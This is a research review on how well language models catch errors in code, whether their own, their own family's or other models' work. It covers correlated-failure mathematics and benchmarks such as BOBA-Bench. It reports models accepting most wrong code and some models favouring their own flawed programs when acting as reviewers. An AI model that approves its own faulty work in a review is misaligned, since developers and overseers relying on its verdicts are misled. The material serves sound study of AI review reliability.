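# Whether language models detect errors in code written by themselves or by models of the same family

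## The question and the probability model behind it

Language models write a growing share of new software, and programmers increasingly use them to check it. Often the same model does both. Researchers ask whether a model detects errors in code it wrote, and whether a related model misses the same errors. They also ask whether a model from another developer, or running the code, would catch more.

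The practice grew out of ordinary code review, in which a programmer proposes a change, called a pull request, and a colleague reads it before it merges into the shared codebase. Models have sped up writing code more than reviewing it. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need*, cite telemetry from more than 10,000 developers in which the time spent reviewing each pull request rose 91% in teams with high AI adoption. They write that a common response is to have a second model review each change before it merges.

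*The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) gives the example of a developer who asks a model for a function that divides a list into pages. The function works on ordinary lists but gets the last page wrong when the number of items is an exact multiple of the page size. The model's own tests do not cover that case, so the bug will be caught only if the reviewer thinks of it. If the reviewer is the same model, it may overlook the case again. This risk can be overstated, though. Textbook mistakes of this kind are common in training data, and when Zietsman planted five of them in short functions, Anthropic's model Claude found all five in every run.

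### Who writes, who reads, and what the reader has to go on

The generator is the model that wrote the code under review. The reviewer is the model that judges the code, lists its errors or corrects it. In self-review, the same model does both, whether it continues the same conversation or starts a new one with only the file. Same-family review uses another model from the generator's developer or model line, such as a small Claude model reviewing the work of a large one. Cross-family review uses a model from a different line. *When Does Verification Pay Off* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models in these three pairings, on reasoning and knowledge tasks rather than code.

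What counts as a family is partly a convention. Lu and colleagues treat the base version of Llama 3 and its post-trained version, which was trained further, as two families because they behave so differently. Brand names are also an unreliable guide, since one of Zietsman's reviewers, Amazon's coding assistant Q, ran on a Claude model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) treats relatedness as a matter of degree because rival companies train on much of the same public code.

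*When Does a Second Model Help* (Song, 2026) distinguishes between reviewing code in a new conversation and reviewing it with a new model. A new conversation removes the exchange in which the generator produced its solution, but the reviewer still has the same weights and training. Using another model changes the weights and training too, and usually also changes the reviewer's general ability. Song acknowledges that swapping reviewers in this way does not separate independence from capability.

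Static review means reviewing code only by reading it. Execution feedback is information obtained by running the code, such as outputs, error messages and test results. The difference matters when comparing studies. The reviewers in the experiment by Shen and colleagues could write and run their own tests, while those in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers* (Jin and Chen, 2026) had only the written requirement and the program.

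Running a program shows what it does, but judging whether that is correct requires an oracle, the software-testing term for whatever supplies the correct expected behaviour. The oracle can be a test derived from the requirements or a person who knows what the customer wanted. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) used a reference program in Python and counted any difference from its output as a failure. In static review, the oracle is usually a paragraph of requirements plus whatever the reviewer knows. Zietsman points out that using a reviewer from a different model family does not supply a missing oracle. In one of his trials, the planted bug broke a medical coding rule that nothing in the program indicated, and four reviewers from three families missed it in every run.

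### Why accuracy misleads

For a reviewer that returns a verdict, the false acceptance rate is the share of wrong programs it calls correct, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct programs it calls wrong. For a reviewer that lists errors instead, the usual measure is recall, the share of known errors it reports. A reviewer that reports two of the five errors planted in a file has a recall of 40%. A reviewer may reject a wrong program for a reason unrelated to the actual error, which counts as a correct rejection but does not increase recall.

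The labels in this literature can mislead because papers define them differently. For Jin and Chen, a "false negative" is a correct program that the model rejects. In *Two Truths and A Lie* (2026), a study of models that check written requirements for flaws, it is the opposite mistake, a flaw that the model fails to flag. Shen and colleagues instead use "false success" and "false alarm". The terms "false acceptance" and "false rejection" are clearer.

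Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, counts accepting a wrong program and rejecting a correct one equally. If 900 of 1,000 programs are correct, a reviewer that approves everything scores 90%, but its false acceptance rate is 100%. A reviewer that catches 70 of the 100 wrong programs and rejects 135 of the correct ones is right 835 times and scores only 83.5%. Yet 765 of the 795 programs it approves are correct, or 96%, compared with 90% for the reviewer that approves everything. On the data in *Two Truths and A Lie*, a model that never flagged anything would have scored 74%.

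Several studies therefore use measures that do not reward indiscriminate approval. Shen and colleagues report "balanced agreement", the average of the share of wrong programs rejected and the share of correct programs accepted. A reviewer that approves everything scores 50%, and the more careful reviewer above scores 77.5%. Lu and colleagues report "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the generator's own success rate. In the example, this is about 6 percentage points for the careful reviewer and zero for the one that approves everything.

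Recall has the reverse weakness. A reviewer can raise it by flagging everything, so a recall figure is nearly impossible to interpret without the false rejection rate. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes pipelines in which one model answers, a reviewer accepts or rejects the answer, and the first model revises. Self-review detected errors at the highest rate of any arrangement tested, but it also rejected 35% of the answers that were already correct and did not significantly improve accuracy.

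### Four explanations for a missed error

A model could approve a wrong program that it wrote itself for at least four reasons, and the remedies differ. A single missed error therefore doesn't show that models cannot detect their own mistakes.

A reviewer that misses errors in its own code may be poor at finding such errors whoever makes them. To check, researchers can give the same reviewer wrong programs from other generators and see whether it misses a smaller share. If the miss rate stays the same, authorship doesn't explain the misses. The programs have to be comparable in difficulty, which is hard to arrange. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, cites evidence that stronger generators leave errors that are harder to detect. A strong model could therefore do badly on its own code only because its remaining errors are subtle.

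The reviewer may instead be lenient toward its own work. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. Self-attribution bias is a narrower effect, in which the model's rating of the same code changes when the conversation presents the code as the model's own. An experiment can isolate self-attribution bias quite cleanly by keeping the code identical and changing only who seems to have written it. That design will not detect a model that favours its own style even when the code is unlabelled. Measuring self-preference requires comparing ratings of programs that are equally good by an outside measure, such as test results.

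A third possibility is that the generator misreads a sentence in the requirement and the reviewer, without favouring the code, misreads it in the same way because the two models interpret text similarly. Correlated errors are errors that two models share more often than their separate error rates would predict. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) calculates the expected number of shared failures by multiplying the two programs' failure counts and dividing by the number of tests. If one program fails 10 tests out of 100 and another fails 20, chance alone gives them about 2 failures in common, so 8 would be a sign of correlation. Some tests are hard for every model, so the paper analyses edge cases separately from ordinary inputs. Evidence that a shared family causes the correlation would be more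 overlap between models of the same family than between equally strong models from different families.

Finally, when another company's model finds an error that self-review missed, that model may be a better reviewer in general, and its different origin may be irrelevant. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed drafts by OpenAI's Codex GPT-5.5, fixing 26 failing programs and breaking 5 working ones. With the roles exchanged, Codex fixed 3 of Claude's failing programs and broke 13 working ones. Both experiments tested cross-family review, so either one alone would have suggested a wrong general rule about it.

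Researchers can address this by having every model review every model's code. They can then estimate each reviewer's general strength from its results on code by other models. The own-model penalty is how much worse reviewers do on their own model's code than on other code, after adjusting for reviewer strength and code difficulty.

### Where the formula comes from

Engineers faced a version of this problem in the 1970s and 1980s, when designers of safety-critical systems proposed having several teams write the same program separately and choosing the output by a vote among the programs. They hoped the versions would fail independently, as hardware components more or less do. If two versions each fail once in a thousand runs and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same run once in a million.

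Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA report, showed why this does not follow even when the teams never speak to each other. They imagined the whole population of programmers who might take on the task and gave each input x a number θ(x), the proportion of that population whose program would fail on x. Two programmers whom one picks at random will both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

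P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E means the average over inputs and Var the variance, a measure of how much θ differs from one input to another. The first term is what independence predicts. The second is never negative, and it disappears only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee give a comparison with coins. Two coins each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and chance decides the condition. Each coin shows tails half the time, yet both show tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25. Neither coin influences the other. They only face the same condition.

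For one hypothetical spread of difficulty, the report calculates that 17 versions would be needed to reach a failure rate that the independence formula predicts for five. An experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson soon confirmed that separately written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and a covariance replaces the variance. The covariance is positive when the methods tend to find the same inputs difficult, and negative when inputs that are difficult for one tend to be easy for the other. In theory, a negative covariance means that programs written by different methods fail together less often than if they failed independently. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) warn in a later survey, *Modelling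 software design diversity*, that nobody could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application, so it has to be measured.

The same mathematics applies to checking. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) compare it to asking a colleague to check your arithmetic because they will probably make different mistakes. They applied the model to an experiment in which 27 students looked for faults in railway signalling programs by reading the code and 36 by testing. The two methods tended to miss different faults. One fault escaped 15% of the readers and 94% of the testers, while another escaped 81% of the readers and 28% of the testers. Across both programs, the model estimated that 24.4% of faults would survive two independent readings, 30.6% would survive two rounds of testing, and 18.9% would survive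 one of each. Testing was therefore the better second check after a reading, even though it was the weaker method on its own.

### The formula for a generator and a reviewer

In code review by models, the first party creates errors and the second fails to notice them. Let g(x) be the chance that the generator errs at place x, and m(x) the chance that the reviewer misses an error there. A "place" can be a programming task, or a kind of situation within one, such as the boundary of a list. An error arises at x and survives review with probability g(x)m(x), provided that the reviewer's luck on the day does not depend on the generator's. Averaging over places gives the rate of surviving errors:

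E[g m] = E[g] E[m] + Cov(g, m).

Ghanem gives this equation for an AI builder and an AI verifier. The first term on the right depends only on how often the builder makes errors and how often the verifier misses them. The covariance depends on whether the verifier tends to miss errors on the same tasks where the builder tends to make them.

An example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the places where a generator can make an error are either easy or hard, and that both kinds are equally common. The generator errs with probability 0.02 at easy places and 0.18 at hard ones, an average of 0.10. If it writes 10,000 programs, half with an easy place and half with a hard one, it gets 100 of the easy programs and 900 of the hard programs wrong. Four different reviewers then read the programs.

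| Reviewer | Miss rate, easy places | Miss rate, hard places | Average miss rate | Covariance | Generator's errors that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weak spots as the generator | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | +0.024 | 74% |
| Equally good everywhere | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| Opposite weak spots | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.024 | 26% |
| Weak but unrelated | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 80% |

The reviewer with the same weak spots misses 20 of the 100 errors at easy places and 720 of the 900 at hard ones, 740 in all. On a test with errors planted evenly over both kinds of place, it would miss half, as would the next two reviewers in the table, so the three would look the same. Han concludes that to learn how often a reviewer accepts a given generator's errors, researchers have to test it on that generator's errors and not on synthetic ones.

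Ghanem proposes measuring the gap by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the generator's own flaws by its miss rate on independently seeded flaws. Here the ratio is 0.74 / 0.50, or 1.48, and a value of 1 would indicate independence. The ratio is useful, but it doesn't identify the cause of a value above 1. By Eckhardt and Lee's argument, errors have a positive covariance when some places in the code are hard for every model, even if the models share no ancestry. Leniency would also raise the ratio, since a reviewer that is lenient toward its own code misses more of its own errors everywhere. Distinguishing these causes requires both a comparison with other reviewers and a test with authorship disguised.

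The formula suits review in a fresh session better than review in the same conversation, where the reviewer can see the generator's reasoning. If that reasoning contains a chance misreading, the misreading may carry over into the review, and more errors would then survive than the formula predicts. The formula also leaves out false rejections, which need to be counted separately.

Repeating the review helps less than one would hope, because the errors that survive a first reading are disproportionately the ones the reviewer finds hard. If the reviewer with the same weak spots reads everything twice, 58% of the errors remain. If the reviewer with opposite weak spots does the second reading instead, only 16% remain. Han works out the general case and gives an example in which half of all candidate answers are correct, the reviewer accepts 30% of wrong ones, and repeated verdicts on the same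 error have a correlation of 0.3. After five unanimous approvals, the chance that an answer is correct would be 99.8% if the verdicts were independent. With the correlation it is 95.3%, so wrong answers among those approved are about twenty times as common as the independence formula suggests.

An unfamiliar reviewer is not necessarily a good one. The reviewer in the last row of the table has no correlation with the generator, but it gives the worst result because it misses so many errors overall. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini similarly point out that pairing the best available method with a very different but much less reliable one can turn out worse than using the best method twice. In the example, a reviewer with no particular weak spots beats the one that shares the generator's weak spots as long as its miss rate stays below 0.74, even though the other reviewer's average miss rate is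 only 0.50.

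## How often models accept wrong code when they judge finished programs

The most direct way to measure error detection is to give a model a finished program, ask whether it is correct, and compare the answer with test results. Researchers have done this since about 2023, but the earliest experiments mostly tested models on their own code. Those experiments could show that models missed errors, but not whether having written the code affected how many they missed.

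### Early studies of self-review

Many researchers first hoped that a model could repair a failing program by criticising it and trying again. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) had a model write a program, ran it on tests, and then had the model explain what had gone wrong and use that explanation to rewrite the program. After accounting for the computation used by the extra attempts, they found that repair was often little better than sampling more programs from scratch. The limiting step was the explanation. When experienced programmers wrote the explanations instead of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, GPT-4 repaired 1.58 times as many programs. This was a weakness in diagnosis, because the tests had already shown that each program failed, whereas a reviewer that only reads the code also has to notice that something is wrong.

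*Fight Fire with Fire* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, could judge short functions it had written by reading alone. On HumanEval-X, which has 164 small problems in each of five programming languages, 314 of the model's 820 programs were wrong. When asked directly whether the code was correct, the model accepted 278 of those 314 (89%). It judged 94% of all its programs correct. In a separate bug-fixing task, it judged 73 of its 80 failed repairs successful.

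Yu and colleagues then told the model that the code did not implement the requirement and asked whether it agreed. On HumanEval-X, the model rejected 100 of the 314 wrong programs, up from 36, but it also rejected 112 of the 506 correct ones, up from 10. Both rates rose by about 20 percentage points, so the model rejected more code overall without getting better at telling wrong programs from correct ones. In one case it rejected a correct PHP function and offered a "correct implementation" identical to the original.

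A third prompt asked for a test report. The model could not run the programs, so it made up test cases and guessed what the program would return. It caught only 14 of the 314 wrong programs, and most of its explanations were inaccurate. Of 48 programs that the model had completed, 13 contained a security vulnerability. The model found one of these when asked the direct question and ten when asked the leading question, but in response to the leading question it also called 31 of the 35 safe programs vulnerable.

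Yu and colleagues had no code by other models for comparison, so GPT-3.5 might have approved nearly any plausible function, whoever wrote it.

### Models judging each other's programs

In *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) had several models judge programs written by models from three open-weight lines, CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder. The only wrong programs they included were what they call counterfeits, which pass some weak check. For problems from HumanEval, a standard set of short Python exercises, a counterfeit had to pass at least 10% of the tests. For LeetCode interview problems, it had to run without crashing or timing out and return a wrong answer. Each test set contained equal numbers of correct programs and counterfeits, so guessing would score 50%.

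CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and GPT-3.5 gave the right verdict about 60% of the time. They did much better on correct programs than on counterfeits, so most of their mistakes were false acceptances. GPT-4 scored about 80% and was not biased toward approval. In some of its errors, it described the problem but still approved the program. For example, it wrote that one function ignored capital consonants, then approved the function on the assumption that the input would be in lower case. The function failed one of the examples in the problem statement.

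Gu and colleagues also removed the problem statement and asked the models what a program would output for a given input. When a counterfeit returned a wrong result, the models often predicted the result a correct program would have returned, though GPT-4 did so less often than the others. For example, one function for checking brackets began with a line that returned False for any text containing a closing bracket, but GPT-4 reasoned that this line did not apply to a matched pair of brackets. It seems a model can guess what a program is for and then read the code as if it did that, which would explain why it misses errors even when the faulty line is easy to see.

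Gu and colleagues also asked each model to repair its program, telling it only that the program was wrong. In most settings, a repair was less likely to succeed than a new attempt from scratch. In the best setting, DeepSeek-Coder on HumanEval, repair did better than a new attempt on 35 of 81 problems.

The experiment found no evidence that models were worse at judging their own counterfeits than those of other models; they did poorly on both. This comparison covers only the open-weight models, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged programs but did not write any. The experiment therefore did not test the strongest reviewer on its own mistakes.

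In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) had eight models, including a GPT-4 model, both write and judge code. The models came from the DeepSeek Coder, CodeLlama and OpenAI GPT families. They wrote functions for CoderEval, a set of Java and Python problems, and then each model judged all the models' functions along with human-written ones, 2,686 in all. The researchers first discarded problems with unreliable tests, including some that an empty function could pass.

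GPT-4-turbo was the best judge but still made many errors. In Java, it accepted 50% of the wrong functions and rejected 28% of the correct ones. In Python, it accepted only 35% of the wrong functions but rejected 54% of the correct ones. The figure of half used to summarise this study therefore applies only to Java. The model accepted fewer wrong functions in Python because it was stricter with all code, not because it judged more accurately. Three other prompts made little difference, including one that asked for no reasoning and one that another team had designed for judging code.

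Crupi and colleagues examined a sample of the misjudgments from all eight models by hand. In 37% of the false acceptances, the model had missed a bug. In 32% it lacked information about the surrounding code, and in 27% the requirement was ambiguous. False rejections most often occurred because the model criticized statements that were not in the function or reported features as missing when they were present.

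The study's experiment with planted bugs is its most useful part for judging later evidence. The researchers took 332 correct functions that both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-turbo had accepted, and made two altered copies of each. One copy contained a small automatically generated bug. The other behaved identically but was written slightly differently, for example with a "while" loop instead of a "for" loop. Both models rejected at least 88% of the copies with planted bugs, but GPT-4-turbo accepted 50% of the wrong Java functions in which models had made the errors themselves. This difference supports Han's warning about testing reviewers on synthetic errors. GPT-4-turbo also rejected 21% of the harmless rewrites in Java and 36% in Python, although it had accepted the originals.

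Crupi and colleagues found that only GPT-4-turbo had a slight bias toward its own code. They subtracted the test result (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure) from the verdict (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) and averaged the differences over programs. GPT-4-turbo overrated its own Java functions by 0.41 and those of the other models by 0.19 to 0.35. The difference was statistically significant, but the effect size was negligible by the standard measure. The scale also makes it hard to compare generators, because a judge can overrate only programs that are wrong, so the score depends on how often each generator fails.

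### Why choosing between two programs is easier

Many evaluations of model judges show two programs and ask which is better. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), by Jiang, Chen and colleagues, tests judges this way on code generation, code repair and test writing. Judges did better when comparing a pair than when scoring each program alone. Results from pairwise benchmarks tend to look better than false acceptance rates, partly for arithmetic reasons.

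Suppose a reviewer gives each program a score for how suspicious it looks. The scores of correct programs follow a bell curve, and those of wrong programs follow the same curve shifted up by one standard deviation. If the reviewer sees one correct and one wrong program and picks the higher-scoring one as wrong, it will be right 76% of the time. If it sees programs one at a time, it has to reject those that score above some cutoff. With the best cutoff and equal numbers of correct and wrong programs, it will be right 69% of the time. If the cutoff is so lenient that 90% of wrong programs get through, its accuracy falls to 54%, even though its scores are as informative as before.

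A model comparing two programs doesn't need a cutoff for what counts as correct, so a general tendency to approve does no harm. It also has a hint about where to look, since any difference in behaviour between the programs must involve an error in one of them. A programmer reviewing a pull request has neither advantage, because there is usually only one version of the change and no guarantee that a correct alternative exists. Comparison also has its own source of error, which is the order of the programs. Jiang, Chen and colleagues found that swapping the order could change a judge's accuracy substantially.

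### Ten recent models in BOBA-Bench

The models in the studies by Yu, Gu and Crupi and their colleagues are now old. The fullest evidence on recent models comes from *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), a study of coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands by themselves. It covers ten models released between May and September 2026. Four are Claude models from Anthropic, three are GPT models from OpenAI, two are GLM models from Zhipu AI, and one is Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

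The benchmark, BOBA-Bench, contains 280 chains of 20 programming requests each, built from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. An agent works through a chain one request at a time, starting a new conversation for each request but keeping the code it has written so far. Hidden tests check the result after every request. The agents completed between 66% and 84% of individual requests, but on average only 51% of chains ended with all tests passing. An agent that began a request on code with an undetected mistake failed about twice as often as one that began on working code. Agents recovered part of this loss when they were told only that a request had failed, so Cuadron and Gupta asked whether another model, or the same one, could supply that message.

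From these runs, the researchers collected 109 wrong implementations by each of the ten models. They paired each with a correct implementation that the same model had written for the same request in another attempt. Every model then reviewed all 2,180 programs, 218 from each author. Because of the pairing, a reviewer cannot score well by noticing that some requests are harder or some authors weaker.

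The reviewers did not know who had written the code, and Cuadron and Gupta removed identifying information from the version history. Each review took place in a fresh container, an isolated computing environment, where the reviewer could make up to 60 model calls and run commands for up to 45 minutes of computing time. The reviewer could accept, reject or abstain. It could also write and run its own tests, and in 94–98% of reviews these tests ran and exercised the code. Restricting the analysis to those reviews changed no rate by more than two points.

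To combine the two kinds of mistake, the researchers use Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing:

J = share of wrong programs rejected + share of correct programs accepted − 1.

This is Shen and colleagues' balanced agreement measure, rescaled so that a perfect reviewer scores 1 and one that approves everything or rejects at random scores 0 instead of 50%.

| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Youden's J | Pairs told apart |
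|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 8% | 0.15 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89% | 3% | 0.08 | 10% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 93% | 1% | 0.05 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95% | 2% | 0.03 | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 55% | 42% | 0.04 | 13% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 58% | 0.01 | 9% |
| GPT-6.1 | 42% | 57% | 0.01 | 8% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 4% | 0.04 | 7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94% | 1% | 0.01 | 4% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 91% | 1% | −0.02 | 4% |

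Some reviews ended without a verdict and count as neither acceptance nor rejection. The two GLM models had enough of these reviews that their J is lower than you would expect from the first two columns.

The seven Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77–95% of wrong code. The three GPT models were stricter, but they also rejected 42–58% of correct code. GPT-6 Astra accepted the least wrong code of any model in the table, but this doesn't show that it could tell wrong code from correct code, because it rejected both at almost the same rate. Neither group was reliable, and Cuadron and Gupta report that the models were right 53% of the time overall.

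The last column gives the share of pairs in which the reviewer rejected the wrong program and accepted its correct twin. The reviewer judged each program separately, rather than choosing between the two as in a pairwise benchmark. GPT-6 Astra did this for 9% of pairs. The share in which it did the reverse, accepting the wrong program and rejecting the correct one, works out to about 7%. It gave both programs the same verdict in the remaining 84% or so, so its verdicts must have depended mainly on something the twins had in common, such as the request or the author's way of writing code. Claude Opus 5.5 got 19% of pairs right and only about 4% backwards, so when it gave the twins different verdicts, it was usually right.

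The value of such a review depends on how common wrong code is. Across the benchmark, agents introduced a new failure in 8.6% of requests. If Opus 5.5 reviewed 1,000 changes with that failure rate and had the error rates in the table, it would approve about 66 of the 86 wrong changes and 843 of the 914 correct ones. Of the changes it approved, 7.3% would be wrong, compared with 8.6% before review. If GPT-6 Astra were the reviewer, 8.4% of approved changes would be wrong, and the developer would also have to deal with more than 500 rejections of correct changes.

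These results are much worse than GPT-4's 80% on counterfeits, but BOBA-Bench is harder in several ways, so the gap doesn't show that models have become worse at review. Gu and colleagues used short standalone programs, while BOBA-Bench uses changes to existing projects. The agents that wrote the wrong implementations had also already missed the errors in them. Agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, and 59% of the failures followed a test run with no errors, so the agents had presumably already fixed the easiest mistakes. Submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, hardly less than the 8.6% for all submissions, because the agents had tested the code against their own understanding of the request.

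Some of the errors were also hard to recognise from the request alone. In 38% of the cases where a chain first went wrong, the new feature worked but the change broke existing behaviour, usually behaviour that an earlier request had introduced. A reviewer can infer from the existing code that this behaviour should be preserved, but the current request may not mention it.

The hidden tests are also open to dispute. Cuadron and Gupta had a model re-examine doubtful failures by running the code, and it attributed 795 of the benchmark's 4,787 failures, about 17%, to tests that were stricter than the written request or conflicted with it. A reviewer that accepts a program that failed because of such a test has not clearly made a mistake. The pairing limits this problem, since each author had passed the same tests in another attempt. Even if 17% of the programs labelled wrong in the review experiment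 were labelled unfairly and Opus 5.5 had accepted all of those, it would still have accepted about 72% of the others.

### Self-review in BOBA-Bench

Every model reviewed every author's code, so each reviewer's verdicts on its own code can be compared with its verdicts on other models' code. The three GPT models accepted their own code more often, whether it was correct or wrong. Each accepted 68–82% of its own wrong implementations, but only 37–52% of other models'. Each also rejected 14–34% of its own correct programs, compared with 45–61% of other models'.

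Three other models showed smaller differences. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong code and 75% of other authors' wrong code. Opus 5 accepted 94% and 88%, and GLM-5.3 accepted 98% and 94%. There was no clear difference for the remaining four models, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.3-Flash and Kimi K3. A model that accepts more than 90% of all wrong code can't accept much more of its own, so these four results are weak evidence that authorship made no difference.

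Whether self-review was worse therefore depends on the measure. For a developer who wants to keep out wrong code, it was clearly worse with the GPT models and Opus 5.5. With the GPT models, however, false acceptances were 30 to 36 points higher and false rejections 27 to 31 points lower, so J differed little. These models could hardly tell wrong code from correct code, whoever wrote it, and they were more inclined to accept their own.

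Opus 5.5, by contrast, was probably worse at telling wrong code from correct code when the code was its own. It accepted wrong code 15 percentage points more often when it had written the code than when another model had. Because it rejected only 8% of correct code overall, fewer false rejections could not fully make up for that increase. The uncertainty is considerable, with a 95% interval of 9 to 21 points for the increase.

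The GPT models may be lenient towards their own code because reviewer and generator interpret the request in the same way, rather than because they prefer their own work. The reviewer was not told which model had written the code, though it might have recognised a familiar style. In a related test, Cuadron and Gupta had four models write test suites from the written request alone, then ran the suites on the correct human implementation. That implementation passed only 30% of the suites by GPT-5.6 and 56% of those by Claude Fable 5, so the suites evidently contained requirements that the original developers had not set. A model's own code is more likely than another model's to meet these extra requirements, whether or not the code is correct. This would explain why the GPT reviewers approved more of their own programs, both wrong and correct. The experiment cannot distinguish this explanation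 from recognition of style.

It also doesn't show whether models are more lenient toward code from their own family. The averages for "other authors" combine the two other GPT models with seven models from other developers. A GPT reviewer that was as lenient toward the other two GPT models' code as toward its own would still show a large gap between its own code and that average.

### Whether stronger generators leave harder errors

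A strong model may also review its own code poorly because its remaining errors are subtle, in which case any reviewer would struggle to find them. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) supports this idea. Models checked answers by generators of different strengths and detected the weak generators' errors more easily. Errors by stronger generators left fewer surface signs, such as a step that contradicts another. The tasks were mathematics, factual knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. The result may not carry over to code, because a program by any author can look reasonable on every line and still fail on a single unusual input.

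The direct evidence from code shows little of the difference that Zhou and colleagues observed. Gu and colleagues found that counterfeits by two stronger generators, CodeLlama 34B and DeepSeek-Coder 33B, were about as hard for reviewers to judge as counterfeits by the weaker CodeLlama 7B and StarCoder. But the researchers had already removed programs that failed their weak checks. Those programs contain the most obvious mistakes, which weak generators presumably make more often, so the filter may have removed much of the difference. All four generators were also far weaker than current models.

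Errors that are harder to detect cannot fully explain the GPT models' results in BOBA-Bench. Such errors would lead a reviewer to accept more of its own wrong code, but not to reject less of its own correct code. The GPT models also weren't the strongest generators. They completed between 45% and 53% of chains, compared with 67% for Opus 5.5 and 62% for Opus 5.

For the Claude models, the explanation remains plausible. The gap between how often they accepted their own wrong code and other authors' was 15 points for Opus 5.5, the strongest generator of the ten, and 5 points for Opus 5, the second strongest. It was not clearly different from zero for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, which were weaker generators. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and Opus 5.5 was also the least lenient of the four, so a gap had more room to appear. Calculating an own-model penalty for Opus 5.5 would require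 subtracting the extra difficulty that its errors pose for the other nine reviewers. If they also accept its mistakes unusually often compared with other authors' mistakes, the 15 points mostly reflect the difficulty of the code.

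## Experiments that keep the code fixed and change who seems to have written it

In BOBA-Bench, a reviewer's own programs differed from those written by other models, so differences in the code could explain part of any gap in acceptance. Another kind of experiment removes that possibility by showing a model the same text twice, once presented as its own work and once as work from an outside source.

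Researchers can easily change who seems to have written a piece of code when they test a chat model. Software labels each part of a conversation with a role, such as "user" or "assistant", and the assistant role marks what the model wrote. The model has no other record of what it wrote, so researchers can put any text in the assistant's turn, a technique called prefilling, and the model will continue as if it had written the text. They can also put the same text in the user's turn and compare the responses.

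### Self-Correction Bench

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, used this method on 14 open-weight models that answer without first writing out a long chain of reasoning. The simplest items ask for the sum of 1 and 1 and supply the answer 3. The wrong answer appears either in the model's own reply, which the model then continues, or in the user's message, to which the model writes a new reply. In Tsui's example, the model corrected the 3 in the user's message but not in its own reply.

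Tsui measures the difference with a ratio:

blind spot = 1 − P(right final answer | error in the model's turn) / P(right final answer | error in the user's turn).

A blind spot of 0 means that the model does equally well wherever the error is placed, and a blind spot of 1 means that it never recovers from an error in its own turn. Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer to 97.4% of school maths problems when the error was in the user's turn and 65.5% when it was in its own, a blind spot of about 0.33. Dividing by the user-turn figure is meant to separate errors the model can't correct at all from errors it fails to correct only in its own turn. A model that corrects an error for a user is evidently able to correct the same error in its own reply.

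The benchmark has three sets of tasks, none involving code: 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school maths problems with mistakes that GPT-4.1 inserted into the solutions, and 448 harder maths problems with genuine mistakes by language models. The table shows the average share of correct final answers.

| Task | Error in user's turn | Error in model's turn | Error in model's turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
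| Trivial questions | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| School maths | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| Harder maths | 62% | 20% | 50% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across the models. The last column shows the results when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error and let the model continue. This cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average, with no further training. "But" and "However" also reduced it, but by less.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data that rarely shows self-correction. People who write or choose example answers prefer polished ones, so the examples seldom contain a mistake followed by its correction. In five common training sets for models that answer directly, the typical example contained no words such as "Wait" or "However". In two sets generated by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other. Some of the difference arises because reasoning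 transcripts are much longer, so a training experiment is better evidence. After Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning transcripts, its blind spot fell by 76%. On school maths, it recovered from 36% of the errors in its own turn, up from 2%.

The kind of training example seems to matter, though. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that training on artificially inserted errors did not teach models to correct their own, even when the inserted errors covered plausible mistakes. Tsui's transcripts may have been more useful because they came from reasoning models that had worked through problems themselves.

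Models that reason before answering had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better with errors in their own turn. Qwen3-14B, which can run with or without reasoning, recovered from 84% of the errors in its own turn with reasoning and 12% without. Adding "Wait" raised the recovery rate without reasoning to 87%. Most models that now write and review code reason first, so the 64.5% average is a poor guide to their performance.

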